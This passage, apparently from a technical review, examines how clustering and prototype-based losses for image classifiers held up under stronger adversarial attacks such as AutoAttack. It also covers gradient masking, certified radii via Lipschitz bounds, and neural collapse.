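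The authors also tested which layers matter, applying the prototype loss at different depths without adversarial training:

| Where the loss applies | PGD | Single step | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.01% | 21.40% | 90.80% |
| First convolution | 0.01% | 23.71% | 74.30% |
| First stage of blocks | 8.04% | 30.96% | 81.92% |
| Second stage | 10.47% | 33.74% | 88.75% |
| Third stage | 11.90% | 39.90% | 90.51% |
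| Last hidden layer | 13.56% | 47.02% | 91.11% |
| Third stage and last hidden layer | 20.70% | 55.36% | 90.63% |
| Second stage, third stage and last hidden layer | 27.23% | 67.71% | 90.45% |

Applying the loss at the first convolution lowers clean accuracy by 16.5 points and doesn't improve accuracy under PGD. The paper's explanation is that early layers can't yet separate the classes. The loss works better at later layers, and applying it at three depths together gives about twice the accuracy of the best single depth.

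The form of the loss seems to matter less than where in the network it is applied, at least on CIFAR-10. In the journal version, Mustafa and colleagues replaced the prototype loss with a triplet loss at the same depths, and accuracy under PGD was 25.51%. But on CIFAR-100, the triplet loss reached only 9.1%, compared with 25.9% for the prototype loss.

All the PGD figures come from a 10-step attack, so they are only as reliable as that attack.

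### Checks for gradient masking

The authors knew that many defences had failed because of masked gradients, so they looked for signs of them. They first attacked the joint loss, giving the attacker access to the learned prototypes. Accuracy under PGD fell slightly, from 27.2% to 27.09% without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.75% with it. This attack was adaptive only in a limited sense, because it changed the quantity that PGD maximises but apparently kept the same short search.

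They then looked for three of the usual warning signs and found none of them:

- PGD left 27.2% accuracy and the single-step attack 67.7%, so many steps beat one.
- Adversarial examples from VGG-19 left 76.4%, so the white-box attack beat the black-box one.
- Accuracy fell as the budget grew, and an unlimited budget reduced it to zero.

Mustafa and colleagues concluded that the defence doesn't mask gradients, but their tests support this only weakly. The first two compared their PGD attack with even weaker ones, a single-step attack and images that hadn't been adjusted to the network under test. PGD can beat both and still miss most of the adversarial examples, so these comparisons reveal masking only when it is bad enough to make PGD do worse than the weaker attacks. Success with an unlimited budget is also little evidence that an attack searches well within a budget of 0.03.

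### The retest

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a released prototype network at ε = 8/255, using the full CIFAR-10 test set:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.16% |
| Figure listed as previously reported | 32.32% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 8.16% |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 1.13% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| All four | 0.28% |

Of the 10,000 test images, the network classified 8,916 correctly before the attack and 28 after it. The attack's budget was about 5% larger than 0.03, a difference far too small to explain the result. As of April 2026, RobustBench still lists the network's best known robust accuracy as 0.28% and ranks it 96th of 99 entries, the last of which is a network with no defence.

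Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 33.91%, close to the 32.32% listed as the earlier figure. The images transferred from VGG-19 had made black-box attacks look almost harmless. If it had been possible to compare the paper's PGD attack with a good black-box attack, the two would have looked about equally strong, which should have raised suspicion about the PGD result.

It isn't entirely clear which network was retested. The appendix to the AutoAttack paper describes it only as a publicly available 110-layer ResNet, without stating whether its training included adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy of 89.16% is lower than that of all three versions in the conference paper. The closest match is in the code repository, where Mustafa and colleagues list 89.55% for clean images and 31.10% under PGD. Their table doesn't mention adversarial training, and the PGD figure is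 much closer to the conference paper's 27.2% than to its 46.7%. So the retested network was probably trained on clean images only.

The origin of the 32.32% figure is also unknown. It doesn't appear among the CIFAR-10 results in either version of the paper or in the repository's table, and the AutoAttack paper gives no source for it. Croce and Hein (2020) warn in *AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies their code, that reported figures may come from part of the test set or from a different network trained with the same defence. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the 0.28% is a direct measurement.

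If the retested network was trained only on clean images, the result doesn't show how robust the adversarially trained version is. That version's 46.7% could well be too high, but adversarial training alone gives substantial robustness, so there is no reason to expect the figure to fall to zero. We still don't know whether the prototype loss adds any further robustness.

### Why ten small steps were not enough

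PGD begins at a random point inside the budget, so each pixel value starts somewhere between −ε and +ε from its original. Ten steps of ε/10 can then move it by at most ε in total. A value that must reach +ε but starts below its original has more than ε to travel, so it can't get there even if the gradient points the right way at every step. On average, this kind of shortfall affects half the pixel values. Any change of direction reduces the net movement further. For example, three steps down and seven up raise a value by only 0.4ε.

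The AutoAttack paper's appendix shows how much the search settings matter. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with 100 steps and 5 restarts, at three different step sizes. The network of Madry's group is a useful comparison:

| Step size | Prototype network | Network of Madry's group |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 17.04% | 44.93% |
| ε/4 | 13.79% | 44.83% |
| 2ε | 4.39% | 46.46% |

Even with a hundred small steps and several restarts, the attack left the prototype network at 17.04% accuracy. Larger steps reduced this to 4.39% with the same amount of computation. Step size made little difference for the Madry group's network, and the largest steps gave the weakest attack.

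A step of 2ε moves every pixel value to one edge of its allowed range, wherever it was before. The attack therefore jumps between corners of the allowed region instead of climbing the loss gradually. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. They suggest that when large steps beat smaller ones, the defence has probably changed the loss surface so that ordinary gradient-based search works badly. By this standard, the prototype network masked its gradients at least partly, although it passed all its authors' checks.

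One possible cause is that the features grow. Large features can produce large logits, and rounding can then make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The appendix gives some evidence against this explanation. The DLR loss avoids this problem, so it should have worked much better than cross-entropy if large logits were the main cause. It did slightly worse at every step size, leaving 22.16% accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 4.90% with steps of 2ε. An uneven loss surface, where small steps get stuck, fits these results better.

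The attack was also stronger when it targeted specific classes. APGD on the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 4.54% when it could aim for any wrong class, and to 1.13% when it tried each of the nine wrong classes in turn. For some images, the attack could evidently reach one wrong class but not another.

A weak attack overestimates the robustness of some defences more than others, so it also distorts comparisons between them. In their transfer tests, Mustafa and colleagues measured 43.70% accuracy for Madry's method at ε = 0.03, close to the 44.04% later measured with AutoAttack for the network of Madry's group at 8/255. The same kind of attack overestimated the prototype network's accuracy by about 30 points. Another comparison, at ε = 4/255, put the adversarially trained prototype network at 69.4% and an adversarial training method by Song and colleagues at 58.1%. AutoAttack lowered the figure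 for Song's method only to 56.51%, but the 69.4% has not been confirmed in this way.

### The journal version and the repository

Neither the journal version nor the repository's description addresses the retest. The journal version may have been written too early to do so, since the newest works in its reference list date from 2019 and AutoAttack appeared in 2020. In November 2025, the repository's front page still listed 31.10% accuracy under PGD and didn't mention AutoAttack.

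In the journal version, Mustafa and colleagues give the PGD step size as ε/4 instead of ε/10, still with 10 steps. Ten steps of ε/4 can move a pixel value by 2.5ε, enough to cross the whole budget, so the attack should be noticeably stronger. But the PGD results in the main table match those in the conference paper to the last decimal, for all five datasets and every version of the training. Two attacks with different step sizes would almost never agree so exactly, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. This leaves some doubt about which attack produced the published 27.2% and 46.7%.

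## Fixed class centres and other clustering losses

A network trained with the prototype conformity loss can lower its loss indefinitely by moving the prototypes apart. Other clustering losses compute the class centres from the features or fix them before training starts. None of the versions trained only on clean images has kept more than a few per cent accuracy when retested. Two methods that added adversarial training have kept about as much robustness as adversarial training gives alone.

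### Centre loss

Centre loss comes from face recognition. Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, used it as a defence. For an image with features $f$ and true class $y$, they minimise

$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f - c_y\|^2$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $c_y$ is the centre of class $y$, and λ is 1. Training updates the centres as the features change. Cross-entropy has to stay in the sum because the second term alone would reach zero if every feature and every centre shrank to zero.

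Compact classes are meant to leave fewer gaps in feature space for an attacker to use. But as with the prototype loss, the network can lower this loss by rescaling its features, in this case shrinking them, without becoming harder to attack.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five networks of each design and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy changed as follows when they added centre loss:

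| Network | Single step | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.91% → 69.56% | 8.47% → 27.61% | 8.98% → 47.06% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.64% → 74.29% | 0.81% → 29.26% | 0.00% → 59.57% |
| DenseNet-40 | 55.44% → 69.92% | 0.29% → 23.91% | 0.00% → 0.18% |

The C&W results in the last column call for caution. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network, with no fixed limit on its size, so it should succeed on nearly every image. It did on DenseNet-40 but failed on more than half of the images on ResNet-18, which suggests that the search did not work properly. Centre loss made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 against an attack that changes a single pixel and uses no gradients. ResNet-18 scored 84.16% without centre loss and 84.68% with it.

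In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained their own centre-loss network as a baseline. Under 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 4.3%, compared with 3.6% for a network trained with cross-entropy alone. When the attack targeted a chosen wrong class, both networks had accuracy of 1% or less. Even against ordinary PGD, with no adjustment for centre loss, the defence seems to add almost nothing at the usual perturbation budget.

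### Preset centres

Pang and colleagues argue that centre loss has to compromise, because one term pulls each class together while cross-entropy spreads the classes out. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss removes the conflict by fixing the centres in advance and dropping cross-entropy:

$$L_{MMC} = \frac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector and $\mu_y$ is the preset centre of the true class. The gradient with respect to the features is $z - \mu_y$, so training pulls each image's features straight towards their centre, and the pull weakens as they get closer. The network can't lower the loss by scaling up its features, because the centres are fixed. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre.

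All the centres have the same length, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. A short calculation gives that angle. If $u_1, \dots, u_L$ are vectors of length 1, one for each of $L$ classes, then

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = L + \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\theta_{ij}$$

The sum on the right has $L(L-1)$ terms, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(L-1)$. The largest cosine can't be below the average, so the best arrangement gives every pair a cosine of $-1/(L-1)$. Two centres point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees. Ordinary networks approach the same arrangement late in training, which is called neural collapse.

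Pang and colleagues set the length of the centres to 10 in their experiments. Any two of the ten CIFAR-10 centres are then 14.9 apart, and an image whose features lie on its class centre is about 7.5 from the nearest boundary.

### The sample-density argument

Pang and colleagues motivate MMC with a result by Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an ordinary one. MMC uses the existing CIFAR-10 images but packs the features of each class tightly, so that each one has many neighbours. Pang and colleagues argue that this gives the network enough local data to learn robustly.

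They define the sample density at a point as the number of training features in a small region around it, divided by the region's volume. The region they use is the thin shell of points with nearly the same loss. For MMC, the points with loss $C$ form a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the class centre, and in $d$ dimensions the density is

$$\text{density} \propto \frac{N_k \, p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

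where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$, and $p_k(C)$ describes how often that class has loss $C$. As the loss falls, the sphere shrinks and the density rises steeply. With 64 dimensions and everything else equal, halving the loss multiplies the density by about 3 billion.

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely as a feature moves away from the decision boundary. Points with the same loss form a flat sheet, instead of the closed sphere produced by a fixed-centre loss. The formula for cross-entropy also groups images by both their true class and the strongest wrong class, which leaves fewer images in each group. ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, has roughly 1,300 images per class but fewer than two per pair of true and wrong classes.

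The mathematics describes where clean images end up in feature space, but the argument that this makes the model robust is much weaker. Schmidt's result concerns the number of different images, and squeezing the same 50,000 images into a smaller volume adds no information about the images in between. Neither the density nor the prototype loss accounts for how far an attack can move the features. Tramèr and colleagues remark that most of the paper's theory has little to do with the defence, and they didn't need it to design their attack.

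### Two retests of MMC

In their own tests at ε = 8/255, Pang and colleagues measured 31.4% accuracy for a 110-layer MMC network under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 2.9% for cross-entropy. Clean accuracy was 93.6%, about one point lower than with cross-entropy. They also trained a 32-layer version on adversarial examples and reported 55.0%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on released networks of both kinds:

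| Attack | MMC alone | MMC with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 80.89% |
| Reported by the authors | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 0.00% | 43.50% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% | 44.06% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% |
| All four | 0.00% | 43.48% |

Without adversarial training, the cross-entropy attack fooled the network on only about 4% of the test images, while the targeted DLR attack fooled it on every one. Both attacks use the same search procedure. An untargeted attack on the DLR loss left only 0.49% of the images correctly classified, so targeting particular classes wasn't the main reason for the difference.

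Tramèr and colleagues attacked MMC separately at ε = 0.031. The network's scores looked strange to them, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then ignored the scores and minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of a wrong class, trying each wrong class in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

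### Why the choice of loss mattered

The strange scores follow from the distances between class centres. If the score of class $i$ is $h_i = -\|z - \mu_i\|^2$, an image whose features lie exactly on its class centre scores 0 for the true class. The other centres are 14.9 away, so every wrong class scores about −222. Softmax gives each wrong class a probability of around $10^{-96}$, which is too small for single precision to represent, so the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

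The other two losses avoid softmax. Because all the centres have the same length, the difference between two scores simplifies to

$$h_t - h_y = 2\,z^\top(\mu_t - \mu_y)$$

for a target class $t$. This is the numerator of the targeted DLR loss, and its gradient with respect to the features is the same everywhere. It points from the true centre towards the target centre, however confident the network is. The loss that Tramèr and colleagues used has the gradient $2(z - \mu_t)$, which is longest when the features are far from the target and vanishes only on arrival.

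Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because dividing the scores should have fixed it but helped only a little. The equal spacing of the centres may be part of the problem. An image at its own centre is equally far from all nine wrong classes, and an untargeted cross-entropy attack pushes it towards all of them at once. The ten centres add up to zero, so the combined push is towards the origin, where all the classes tie. The origin is 10 units away, while the boundary with any single class is only 7.5 units away, so an attack aimed at one class has a shorter path.

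It's unclear why cross-entropy attacks left accuracy at 24% in one retest and 89.48% in the other. Tramèr and colleagues may have used a different network or computed its scores differently. The 24% is close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues reported for their 32-layer network.

### The authors' own adaptive attacks

The MMC paper describes several adaptive attacks, including one that minimises the same distance to a wrong centre, although Tramèr and colleagues write that it doesn't analyse any. Pang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the MMC loss in PGD, which avoided the rounding problem. Accuracy was still 31.4% under the untargeted attack and 34.4% under the targeted one.

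The untargeted version pushes the features away from their own centre, which is a poor way to change the network's answer. Suppose the features move outwards from the origin, past their centre at distance 10, to distance 30. They are now 20 from their own centre but 32.7 from every other centre, so the network still gives the right answer. An attack can therefore reach a very high loss without producing an adversarial example.

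The targeted version doesn't have this flaw, but it apparently targeted only one wrong class per image. If each attempt failed on 34.4% of the images and the failures were independent, nine attempts would all fail on fewer than one image in 10,000. The failures aren't independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but trying every class could still account for most of the gap between 34.4% and less than 0.5%.

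Pang and colleagues checked their attacks by running PGD with 100 and 200 steps and with random restarts. Accuracy stayed about where it was after 50 steps, which showed that the attack had finished optimising its loss, but not that the loss was the right one. They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, with increasingly large samples. On the 32-layer network, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then to 37%, close to the 36.0% they had measured with ten steps of PGD. They took this agreement as evidence against gradient masking, although two weak attacks can also agree.

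### MMC with adversarial training

With adversarial training, the network is more robust and keeps 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The cross-entropy attack still overestimates its robustness, leaving 57.07% accuracy, nearly 14 points more than the targeted DLR attack. On the adversarially trained network from Madry's group, the same two attacks differed by only half a point.

The original results also contained a warning sign. When Pang and colleagues doubled the usual perturbation budget, the accuracy of one adversarially trained MMC network under 50-step PGD fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%, while adversarial training with cross-entropy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%. Such a small drop is more likely to mean that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist than that the network can withstand larger perturbations.

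### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, start from adversarial training and change the last layer. A logit without its constant term is the product $\|w_j\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $j$. Hypersphere embedding rescales both vectors to length 1, so that only the cosine remains. During training it also subtracts a margin $m$ from the true class's cosine:

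$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. With a margin of 0.2, an image whose cosines are 0.7 for the true class and 0.5 for the runner-up counts as a tie, and training keeps pushing until the lead is larger. Unlike MMC, the method has no preset centres, and the network still learns the direction of each class.

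The paper gives two main reasons why this should suit adversarial training. First, changing the length of the feature vector can't change the predicted class when there is no constant term, so an attack wastes any part of its budget that it uses to change the length. Rescaling makes the attack used in training focus on the angle and find useful examples in fewer steps. Second, the network can't reduce its loss by lengthening the features of images it already classifies correctly, so training focuses more on difficult images.

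The measured gains depend heavily on the attack. The method was added to three forms of adversarial training and tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. TRADES and adversarial logit pairing both add a term that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images similar. The feature attack in the table works on the hidden features instead of the class scores.

| Training | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB | Lowest of all attacks |
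|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% | 51.23% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 57.59% | 52.88% | 54.45% | 52.88% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 50.13% | 49.55% | 50.54% | 49.55% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 51.78% | 48.64% | 51.86% | 48.64% |
| TRADES | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% | 53.58% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 60.75% | 58.13% | 53.50% | 53.50% |

Under PGD, two of the three methods gain about 6 points. When each network is scored by its lowest result, PGD training gains 1.7 points, logit pairing loses 0.9 and TRADES doesn't change. One possible reason for the difference is that cosines lie between −1 and 1, so softmax gives all the classes fairly similar probabilities unless the attacker rescales the cosines. The cross-entropy gradient then again pulls towards many wrong classes at once.

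RobustBench lists a hypersphere network at 53.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.42% for an adversarially trained network of the same design by Rice and colleagues. A third network of this design, from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, reaches 54.39%, so the hypersphere network's gain of 0.3 points is within the range that other differences in training can produce. In a fast form of adversarial training, the method added only six seconds to a run of about 11 minutes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two loss terms based on the angles, on the grounds that existing adversarial training methods do not use the angles.

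### ClusTR

*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) returns to training on clean images. Its method, ClusTR, trains a network with cross-entropy, then removes the last layer and continues training with the Magnet loss. This loss allows several clusters per class, and pulls each image towards the nearest cluster of its own class and away from clusters of other classes. A standard clustering algorithm recomputes the cluster centres after every pass through the training images.

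The theory behind ClusTR includes the quantity that the density argument leaves out. If the network's Lipschitz constant is $K$, a change of length $\|\delta\|$ in the image moves the features by at most $K\|\delta\|$. For an image closest to centre $\mu_1$, with $\mu_2$ the nearest centre of another class, the answer can't change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\|f - \mu_2\|^2 - \|f - \mu_1\|^2}{2K\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|}$$

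Multiplying all the features by ten doesn't change this radius, because the numerator and the denominator both grow a hundredfold. But the Magnet loss affects only the numerator, and nothing in the training limits $K$. If the two centres are 10 apart and the image lies on its own centre, the guaranteed radius is $5/K$. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the guarantee would cover it only if $K$ were below 2.9. Alfarra and colleagues computed exact radii for a small network with 20 hidden units on artificial data, but relied on PGD for image classifiers.

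The ClusTR paper reported that its method beat adversarial training by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on SVHN at ε = 8/255. RobustBench lists a ClusTR network with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, one place above the undefended network at the bottom.

The original attack maximised cross-entropy on the cluster probabilities, which probably caused the same problem as in MMC. ClusTR scores each cluster by $-\|f - \mu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between the training images and their own cluster centres. More compact clusters make σ smaller and the gaps between scores larger. If another class's centre is 20σ away, its score is 200 below that of the true cluster, and the gradient rounds to zero. Successful clustering would then make the attack fail without making the network robust.

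### A kernel-based mapping

Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, change the network itself by passing its convolutional features through radial basis functions, whose outputs depend on the distance between the features and a reference point. The network learns how to measure that distance and can give some directions more weight than others. They aim to place the classes so far apart that a small change to an image can't move it across a class boundary. In tests on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, they reported better resistance to attacks with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

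Croce and Hein retested the MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and found 0.00% accuracy, compared with a reported 64.25%. APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 30.50%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 0.00% by itself. Fixed-step PGD beat APGD on cross-entropy, as it did on the prototype network, which again suggests that the loss surface hinders ordinary gradient search.

### The Gaussian simplex loss

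*Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) appeared three years after the retests of MMC, but its loss uses a similar idea. The network has one output per class. The target distribution for class $i$ is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 70 on axis $i$ and at 0 on all the others, so any two centres are 99 apart. The loss compares the mean and spread of each class in a training batch with its target, and a further term controls how often outputs fall far from the centre. The network predicts the class whose output is largest.

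On CIFAR-10, Ali and colleagues report about 85% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.04. The highest figure on RobustBench is 73.71%, at the smaller budget of 0.031 and with 300 million extra synthetic training images. The paper's gradient attacks were weak by current standards. They included the single-step method, 5-step PGD, a 5-step targeted attack, and the older DeepFool and JSMA attacks. Ali and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack or an attack that minimises the distance to a wrong class's centre, and RobustBench has no entry for the method.

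They also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack, which reduced accuracy to about 57% at ε = 0.02, half the budget used for PGD. The two tests may have used different networks, but a black-box attack that does much better than PGD with a smaller budget is a classic sign of masked gradients. The 85% accuracy under PGD is therefore not good evidence of robustness.

### Clean images and attacked images

The figures below are for CIFAR-10, except the MNIST result for the kernel mapping. The networks and attacks differ, so the table is a guide to how well each claim held up, but it doesn't rank the methods.

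| Method | Trained on adversarial examples? | Authors' figure | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | No | 29.26% | 4.3% (PGD) |
| MMC | No | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| ClusTR | No | 3 points above adversarial training | 0.00% |
| Kernel-based mapping | No | 64.25% | 0.00% |
| Gaussian simplex loss | Tested both ways | About 85% | None |
| MMC with adversarial training | Yes | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Hypersphere embedding | Yes | 57.59% | 53.74% |

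The last two rows don't show that clustering added anything to adversarial training. Hypersphere embedding has the closest to a fair comparison, and its lead is 0.3 points. The only same-network comparison for MMC comes from its own paper, where adversarial training scored 53.9% with cross-entropy and 55.0% with MMC. AutoAttack later lowered the MMC figure by 11.5 points, about ten times the claimed gain. Madry's group reached 44.04% with ordinary adversarial training, but on a much larger network, so the MMC loss may have helped a little, made no difference or done some harm.

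## Why well-separated classes can still be attacked

A gap between classes protects an image only if an attack can't move the image's features across it. The network's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs, so it limits how far an attack can move the features. The clustering losses don't stop K from growing.

### The guaranteed radius

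Take a classifier that picks the class with the nearest centre. An image's features lie at distance $a$ from the right centre and at a larger distance $b$ from the nearest wrong one. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, the features move by at most $K\|\delta\|$. The right centre is then at most $a + K\|\delta\|$ away, and every wrong centre is at least $b - K\|\delta\|$ away. The answer can't change while $a + K\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $b - K\|\delta\|$, which gives

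$$\|\delta\| < \frac{b - a}{2K}$$

The 2 appears because the same movement can take the features away from the correct centre and towards a wrong one. The right-hand side is a certified radius, which means no adversarial example exists within it.

With distances of 3 and 1 and K = 10, the radius is (3 − 1)/(2 × 10) = 0.1. Multiplying all the features by ten also multiplies K by ten, so the radius is 20/200, which is still 0.1. The prototype loss of Mustafa and colleagues rewards larger features, but scaling them up this way doesn't widen the radius.

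The radius from this half-gap formula can be far too small. ClusTR's guarantee instead used the exact distance from the features to the flat boundary between two centres, which is $(b^2 - a^2)/2D$, where $D$ is the distance between the centres. Suppose the features are 10 from the right centre and 10.5 from the wrong one, and the centres are 3 apart. Half the gap is 0.25, but the boundary is 1.7 away. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, compared the two formulas on MNIST with a classifier that works directly on pixels, so K is 1. The average radius was 0.39 from half the gap and 1.86 from the flat boundary, while the smallest change that altered the answer averaged 1.99. A small certified radius therefore doesn't show that an image is easy to attack.

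### How small K has to be

An attack on a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. The half-gap formula covers an attack of that length only if $b - a$ exceeds about 3.5K. With $b = 3$ and $a = 1$, K would have to be below 0.57. The preset centres of the MMC loss are 14.9 apart, so K would have to be below 4.3 even for an image exactly on its centre.

Guaranteeing robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 is stricter than resisting every 8/255 attack, because the guarantee must also cover turning a single pixel from black to white, a change of length $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. Certified methods usually aim for a much smaller radius. A common ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.14, about a twelfth of 1.74.

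Finding K is hard as well. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the usual shortcut of multiplying the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, and the common activation functions have a constant of 1. The product is a valid upper bound on K but often a very loose one. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if the ten never all double the same change to the image.

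Even improved bounds on the Lipschitz constant K are still large. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reduced the certified constant of a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. When K describes the class scores rather than the features, the certified ℓ2 radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt{2}K$. At K = 13.58, certifying an input against perturbations of length 1.74 would require a gap of about 33.

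### Neural collapse

Ordinary training already produces tight, evenly spaced clusters if it continues long enough after the network has learned to classify every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse in 2020. It has four parts:

- The features of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean, with the widest possible equal angles between them.
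- The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class means.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Compactness and separation are not enough to make a network robust, although some early work on neural collapse suggested that it helps against attacks. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG network and an 18-layer ResNet for 400 epochs each, long enough for the features to collapse. When they attacked the training images with 10 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 0%.

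They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each input value, which hardly disturbed the clusters. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 1.74, the same as the longest change PGD could make. A network can therefore be very stable in almost every direction and still have a few directions in which a change of that length moves the features to another class.

Su and colleagues also grouped the attacked features by the wrong class the network assigned, and found that each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class. In a second test, they aimed every image at the next class in the list, and the attack succeeded every time. The attacked classes again had nearly equal angles between them, although their distances from the centre varied and the individual features were more scattered. They call this "cluster leaping".

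Su and colleagues confirm that neural collapse is a property of training images and that features of test images remain more spread out. But their main attacks were on the training images, where the classes were almost perfectly separated, so poor clustering can't explain the failure.

With adversarial training, the features collapsed on both clean and attacked training images, and the two sets of class means coincided, though the attacked features were more spread out around them. Clustering accompanied robustness here because the training had also limited how far an attack could move the features. But networks trained with TRADES fitted the training data equally well, even though their features were roughly ten times as spread out and their class means were not evenly spaced. Neural collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. On test images, the robust networks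 stayed below 40% accuracy under attack and their attacked features did not collapse, so the geometry of training images is a poor guide to that of new ones.

Su and colleagues also built nearest-mean classifiers from the early layers of the ordinary networks. These classified about 40% of the adversarial examples correctly, though the full network got all of them wrong. The attack targeted the full network, so this result only shows how well the examples transfer to the early-layer classifiers. An attack on those classifiers themselves could succeed much more often.

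### Learning a distance with a guarantee

K is easiest to control when the feature map is linear. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, learn a matrix $G$ that transforms the image before a nearest-neighbour classifier compares distances. For an image $x$, a neighbour $x^+$ of the same class and a neighbour $x^-$ of another class, the smallest change that brings $x$ as close to $x^-$ as to $x^+$ has length

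$$\frac{\|G(x - x^-)\|^2 - \|G(x - x^+)\|^2}{2\,\|G^\top G(x^+ - x^-)\|}$$

provided that $x$ starts closer to $x^+$. The numerator measures separation, and the denominator measures how strongly the transformation responds to a change in the image. Rescaling $G$ doesn't change the result. Their method, ARML, adjusts $G$ to increase this length for randomly chosen nearby neighbours.

They compared it with plain pixel distance and with older methods that learn a distance for accuracy alone. One of these, large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), keeps neighbours of the same class close and pushes other classes away by a margin. Another, neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), maximises a smoothed version of nearest-neighbour accuracy. On MNIST, the share of images classified correctly under the best possible attack was:

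| Distance | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel distance | 96.7% | 88.8% | 72.6% | 47.9% |
| NCA | 97.5% | 86.0% | 54.8% | 16.1% |
| LMNN | 96.8% | 35.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ARML | 97.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

These figures are exact because Wang and colleagues can compute the smallest successful change for a single nearest neighbour, so gradient masking can't affect them. LMNN enforces a margin between classes, but at a radius of 1.0 it loses nearly all the robustness of plain pixel distance. The margin is in the transformed space, and the transformation can create it by amplifying certain directions. A small change to the image along those directions is then enough to cross the margin.

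ARML does not reduce clean accuracy here, but it improves on plain distance by only about 5 points at a radius of 1.0. Its guarantee also applies only to linear transformations. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020), which has a similar aim and widens the margin in the input space, also leaves nonlinear methods to future work.

### Prototypes in pixel space

Voráček and Hein learn prototypes in pixel space, 400 per class on MNIST. Training maximises a lower bound on each image's distance to the decision boundary, up to a cap, so that a few very safe images can't make up for many vulnerable ones. After training, they compute the exact distance to the boundary for each test image, in about half a second for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST.

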